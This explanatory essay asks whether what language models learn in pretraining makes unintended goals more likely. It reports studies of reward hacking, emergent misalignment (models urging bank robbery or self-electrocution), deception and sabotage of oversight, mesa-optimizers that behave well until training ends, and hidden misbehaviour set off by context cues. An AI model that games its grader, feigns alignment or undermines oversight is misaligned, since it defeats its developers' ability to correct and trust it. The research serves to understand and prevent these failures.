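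Even with reliable graders, a model might end up seeking reward because reward-seeking models learn faster. Working out what a test checks is often a quick way to find out what a vague task requires, which helps a model whether or not it cares about the user.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to remove once a model has it, because training can't penalize a model for correctly predicting what will be rewarded. A developer could include tasks in which the model is likely to misjudge the grader, so that a reward-seeker would lose reward, but the simplest lesson for the model to learn from that is to judge the grader more accurately.

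## Does learning before reward make unintended goals more likely?

A model can't seek its grader's approval unless it has some idea of what a grader is. Language models usually get that idea from pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, in which they learn to predict huge amounts of text. They read about graders, vases and bank robberies before anyone rewards them for completing a task. This puts them in roughly the position of Seward's rats, which knew the maze before they found food in it. There is an argument that it also makes unintended goals more likely:

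1. Knowledge that an agent gains without reward can serve any goal.
2. The agent acquires a goal later, from much less evidence, and the goal attaches to a concept the agent already has.
3. If training picks out the wrong concept, the agent can pursue it with all the skill that its knowledge provides.
4. Some of that skill may not show until the agent has a use for it, so earlier tests can miss it.

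Learning before reward could instead make unintended goals less likely. An agent that has already learned a great deal has probably learned the concept its designers have in mind, so a little training may be enough to make that concept its goal.

### How a goal could attach to the wrong concept

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory describes how values might grow out of earlier thoughts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. If this is right, what a learner already thinks about affects which values it can form.

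Turner once used this idea to argue that agents would rarely come to seek reward, since an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Turner no longer accepts that argument for language models, because they know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a model that cares mainly about its reward signal. Others disagree, including the writer Gwern, who thinks reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*.

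In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered a network that searches for plans to achieve its own objective, which may differ from the one that training rewards. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. If it understood the training objective, that understanding could make two outcomes possible. Training might make the network's own objective refer to that understanding, which is close to what the designers want. Or the network might keep a different objective and use its understanding to behave well until training was over.

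Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what people intend. Many kinds of training teach the same ways of thinking accurately, because the same methods work in many fields. But these methods don't determine what the system is trying to achieve, and Soares sees no similarly strong pressure for its goal to match what people want. For example, a robot that is wrong about where the food is can learn from a wasted trip, but a robot that prefers the lamp may have no false beliefs, so better predictions won't change its preference.

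Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and it produced people who enjoy food and sex. When people became clever enough to understand natural selection, they invented condoms rather than trying to spread their genes.

Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope expect alignment to generalize further than capabilities, because knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Someone who has no idea how to make a plague can still be against making one. People could therefore give a model preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. Developers can also test a model and retrain it, which nobody did with early humans. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains produce motivation, thinks the disagreement depends partly on supervision. In his view, the optimistic position suits systems that people check at every step, while the pessimistic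 one suits systems that keep learning on their own and discover options their developers never considered.

Soares's argument is a good reason to think that knowledge alone won't correct a wrong goal. We can infer much less from it about how often training will produce a wrong goal, because training also rewards some goals over others.

### Why a little training might be enough

A simulation of every molecule in Alice's body would contain everything about her values, but nobody would know where to find them. Concepts are easier to find in a neural network. A network trained to predict images often represents "tree" with a single neuron or a single direction in its internal activity. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, suggests that this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that keeps the information relevant to distant things and discards the rest. For example, the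 exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to someone across a field. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would represent human values in a similarly simple way.

Suppose a designer then trains such a network on people's ratings. The ratings are only a proxy for what people want, because raters make mistakes. But a network that already has a concept of what people want can score well by using it. The ratings have to be good enough to pick out this concept, and noisy enough that the network doesn't learn to predict the rating process itself. Wentworth admits that ratings may be unable to meet both conditions, and puts the chance of success at this stage at 10–20%. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, consistent with an overall estimate of about 10%. So Wentworth himself expected this training to fail, most likely because developers would select systems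 that only looked as if they were doing what people wanted.

Wentworth has since become more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but less sure that human values are. If human values aren't natural abstractions, a network might have clear concepts of Alice and of a vase without an equally clear concept of what Alice wants.

Concepts learned before reward could help an agent settle on a goal in fewer rewarded runs. Suppose it has 1,000 concepts that could become its goal, and each rewarded run rules out half of the wrong ones. About ten runs would leave only one, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An agent without those concepts would also have to learn them from reward, which would take far longer. But early learning doesn't make the training less ambiguous. If a lamp always burns beside the food, the agent will still be left with both "food" and "lamp". Early learning can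 also add "whatever my grader rewards" to the candidates, and that goal fits every rewarded run.

### Bad advice about cars

Researchers can use fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on a narrow set of examples, to see what a model connects a new lesson to. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, a result they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to get money quickly.

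Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with one set of correct answers, one of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these sets, tested them on 44 unrelated prompts, and counted answers as misaligned only if they showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, but the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

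Reinforcement learning also made the reasoning model o3-mini broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues therefore think that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. We would expect this result if a model needs little evidence to form a goal around a concept it already has.

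However, training in these experiments deliberately encouraged bad answers, and only their spread to other subjects was unexpected. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct. A more realistic case is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Domingues and colleagues list a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which reward hacking led to emergent misalignment in production reinforcement learning, the kind developers use for their actual models. But Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, without broad misalignment. With data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or fine-tuning had made it slightly incoherent.

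The size of the effect also varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out items on the subject of the training. They measured each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from misbehaving 20% of the time to 60% has a shift of 0.5. The table averages over the 13 datasets.

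| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in capability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

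Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Ministral may have scored high partly because it lost ability. Qwen3.8 may have scored near zero because its unusual design let the fine-tuning method adjust only some parts of the network. Larger models were not clearly safer or more vulnerable. Averaged over these models, the insecure-code dataset produced no misaligned answers on Betley and colleagues' eight original questions, though it did increase discrimination.

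### Was the misalignment already there?

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They built it from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked ten that strongly influenced misalignment, and the most influential corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. References to taking on a "bad boy" persona also appeared in the reasoning of some of the o3-mini models.

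It may also be easier for a model to learn to behave badly in general than to behave badly in only one area. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that training reaches the general solution more efficiently and that this solution is more stable. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules while training a model on risky financial advice. None produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere.

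A model's internal response to each test question, recorded before the narrow training, predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterwards. Part of the outcome was therefore predictable from what the model had learned earlier. The rest depended on other things, including the dataset, since the same model gave misaligned answers to different questions after training on different kinds of bad advice.

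Another possible explanation is that narrow training makes a model forget some of its earlier safety training and return to habits it picked up from its pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. The misaligned models tended to do badly on the same questions as the pretrained model, but the average correlation was only about 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the variation. In their tests, training on even the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, although training on the most downvoted answers caused more.

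Forgetting safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had any. That version scored 7% for misalignment beforehand, and training on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

The evidence is fairly good that narrow training draws on something learned in pretraining, but it is not clear that this is a single villainous character. If it were, models with the same overall rate of misalignment should misbehave in similar ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that scored identically on Betley and colleagues' questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. These tests also mostly record a model's answers to questions. A suggestion to rob a bank is not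 evidence that the model steers towards any particular outcome, so the results are better evidence of the character a model adopts than of its goals.

Good behaviour can also return quickly. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, training it on 200 harmless examples was then enough to suppress the misalignment completely, and in some cases the examples were unrelated to alignment. This supports the hopeful argument, since the model evidently still had the character its developers wanted.

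### Changing what a model reads first

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the material about AI in the training text. One model trained on ordinary text. Another trained on text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the documents. Two more trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model questions with two possible actions, such as making a successor AI follow its developers' specification or making it loyal to the model's own values.

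| What the model read | Misaligned choices, topics the artificial documents covered | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Part of the difference survived later training. All the models went through the same fine-tuning, which included safety examples. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made 9% misaligned choices, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later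 training.

The results count against the premise that knowledge gained without reward can serve any goal equally well. Knowing the way to the water doesn't by itself make a rat walk there. But a language model acts by producing text, which it learns to do by predicting text, so learning what AI assistants usually do is already close to learning to do it. Learning from ordinary discussion of AI made misaligned choices more common, while learning from stories about well-behaved AI made them much rarer, so the effect depends on what the model learns.

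It is less clear whether the effect extends to a model's behaviour in real tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from a similar experiment, which trained models on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI during midtraining, a late stage of pretraining. The documents changed the models' behaviour on tests that resembled them. On realistic conversations and agent tasks, however, the models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI. The training may have changed the models' answers to questions about AI more than their behaviour on tasks.

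### Rarer but worse

Early learning could make wrong goals less common and still increase the harm they do. Suppose, using invented numbers, an agent without early learning has a 20% chance of acquiring a wrong goal and a 30% chance of achieving whatever goal it has, so its chance of achieving a wrong goal is 6%. If early learning lowers the chance of acquiring a wrong goal to 10% but raises the chance of achieving any goal to 90%, the chance of achieving a wrong goal rises to 9%. A study that counts only how often models acquire wrong goals could therefore miss part of the danger.

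The skill may also be hard to see in advance. Blodgett's rats showed little sign of what they had learned until there was food in the maze, and Xiong and colleagues' language models probably had some mathematical ability before their unmarked practice that ordinary tests missed. A bad tendency can stay hidden too. Domingues and colleagues cite work showing that after some treatments for emergent misalignment, a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when something in the context triggers it. Looking inside the model may help, since the toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before Wang and colleagues could detect any misalignment in a model's answers. But none of these studies shows a model with a hidden goal waiting for the chance to use its full abilities.

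### Where the comparison with animals fails

Byrnes first compared rats that lack salt with AI systems in 2020, in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*. "Inner alignment" means getting a trained system to pursue the goal its training was meant to instill. Byrnes now considers that post full of mistakes and recommends *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* instead. The later post divides the rat's brain into a part that learns about the world and an inborn part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that determines what is good given the state of the body. The inborn part has very little information about the world. It receives a few simple predictions from the learning part, such as that salt is about to arrive, and responds according to whether the body needs salt. Predictions about outcomes several steps away mostly don't reach it. This would explain why a thirsty rat has to taste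 a drink to learn its value, while a rat short of salt is drawn to the salt lever at once.

A rat inherits an evaluator in its brain that links salt to a bodily need, whatever else the rat learns, and a chick inherits a rough filter for what a parent should be like. A pretrained language model inherits nothing like these, so later training is less constrained and can give it a good goal or a bad one.

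A model also has no body whose needs change. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, reversing the animals' need for sodium reversed their preferences without further training. To change a model's preferences permanently, developers usually have to retrain it, which alters the same network that stores its knowledge. All the fine-tuned models Domingues and colleagues tested became less coherent, by up to 26.5 percentage points, and two lost more than five points of ability. The comparison with rats therefore overstates how cleanly a model's goals can be separated from its knowledge.

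Pretraining also differs greatly from exploring a maze without food. Nobody scored Blodgett's rats, but pretraining scores a model's prediction of every word and adjusts the network to improve it, even though the model has no outside task. Unlike the maze, the text is also full of people with goals a model could copy, and the model encounters these before its developers try to give it a goal.

### An experiment that could decide

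Tice and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this, because their models were first trained on different text and then had the same later training. But that later training was not designed to leave the goal ambiguous, and all the models were pretrained, so the experiment can't compare them with models that learned only from reward. A more decisive experiment would vary the early learning and then use a reward that fits two goals equally well.

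A good first test would use agents in a maze. One group would have no training before reward. The others would first explore without reward, in mazes that contained food but no lamps, lamps but no food, both in separate places, or neither. All the groups would then train with reward in mazes where the food was always beside a lamp, until they all reached the food equally often. Finally, the experimenters would put the food and the lamp in different places and record where each agent went.

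If early learning in itself makes unintended goals more likely, all four groups that explored should go to the lamp more often than the group that didn't. If the content of the learning matters more, agents that had seen only lamps or only food should favour the object they had seen. The experimenters could also separate the food from the lamp in 1% or 10% of the training runs. If the hopeful argument is right, agents familiar with both objects should need the fewest such runs to learn the intended goal.

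A version for language models could use tasks where what the user wants conflicts with what the grader rewards, and filter discussion of graders out of the pretraining text. It would be expensive, since each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. It also couldn't include the group that learned nothing beforehand, because a language model with no pretraining couldn't read the task.
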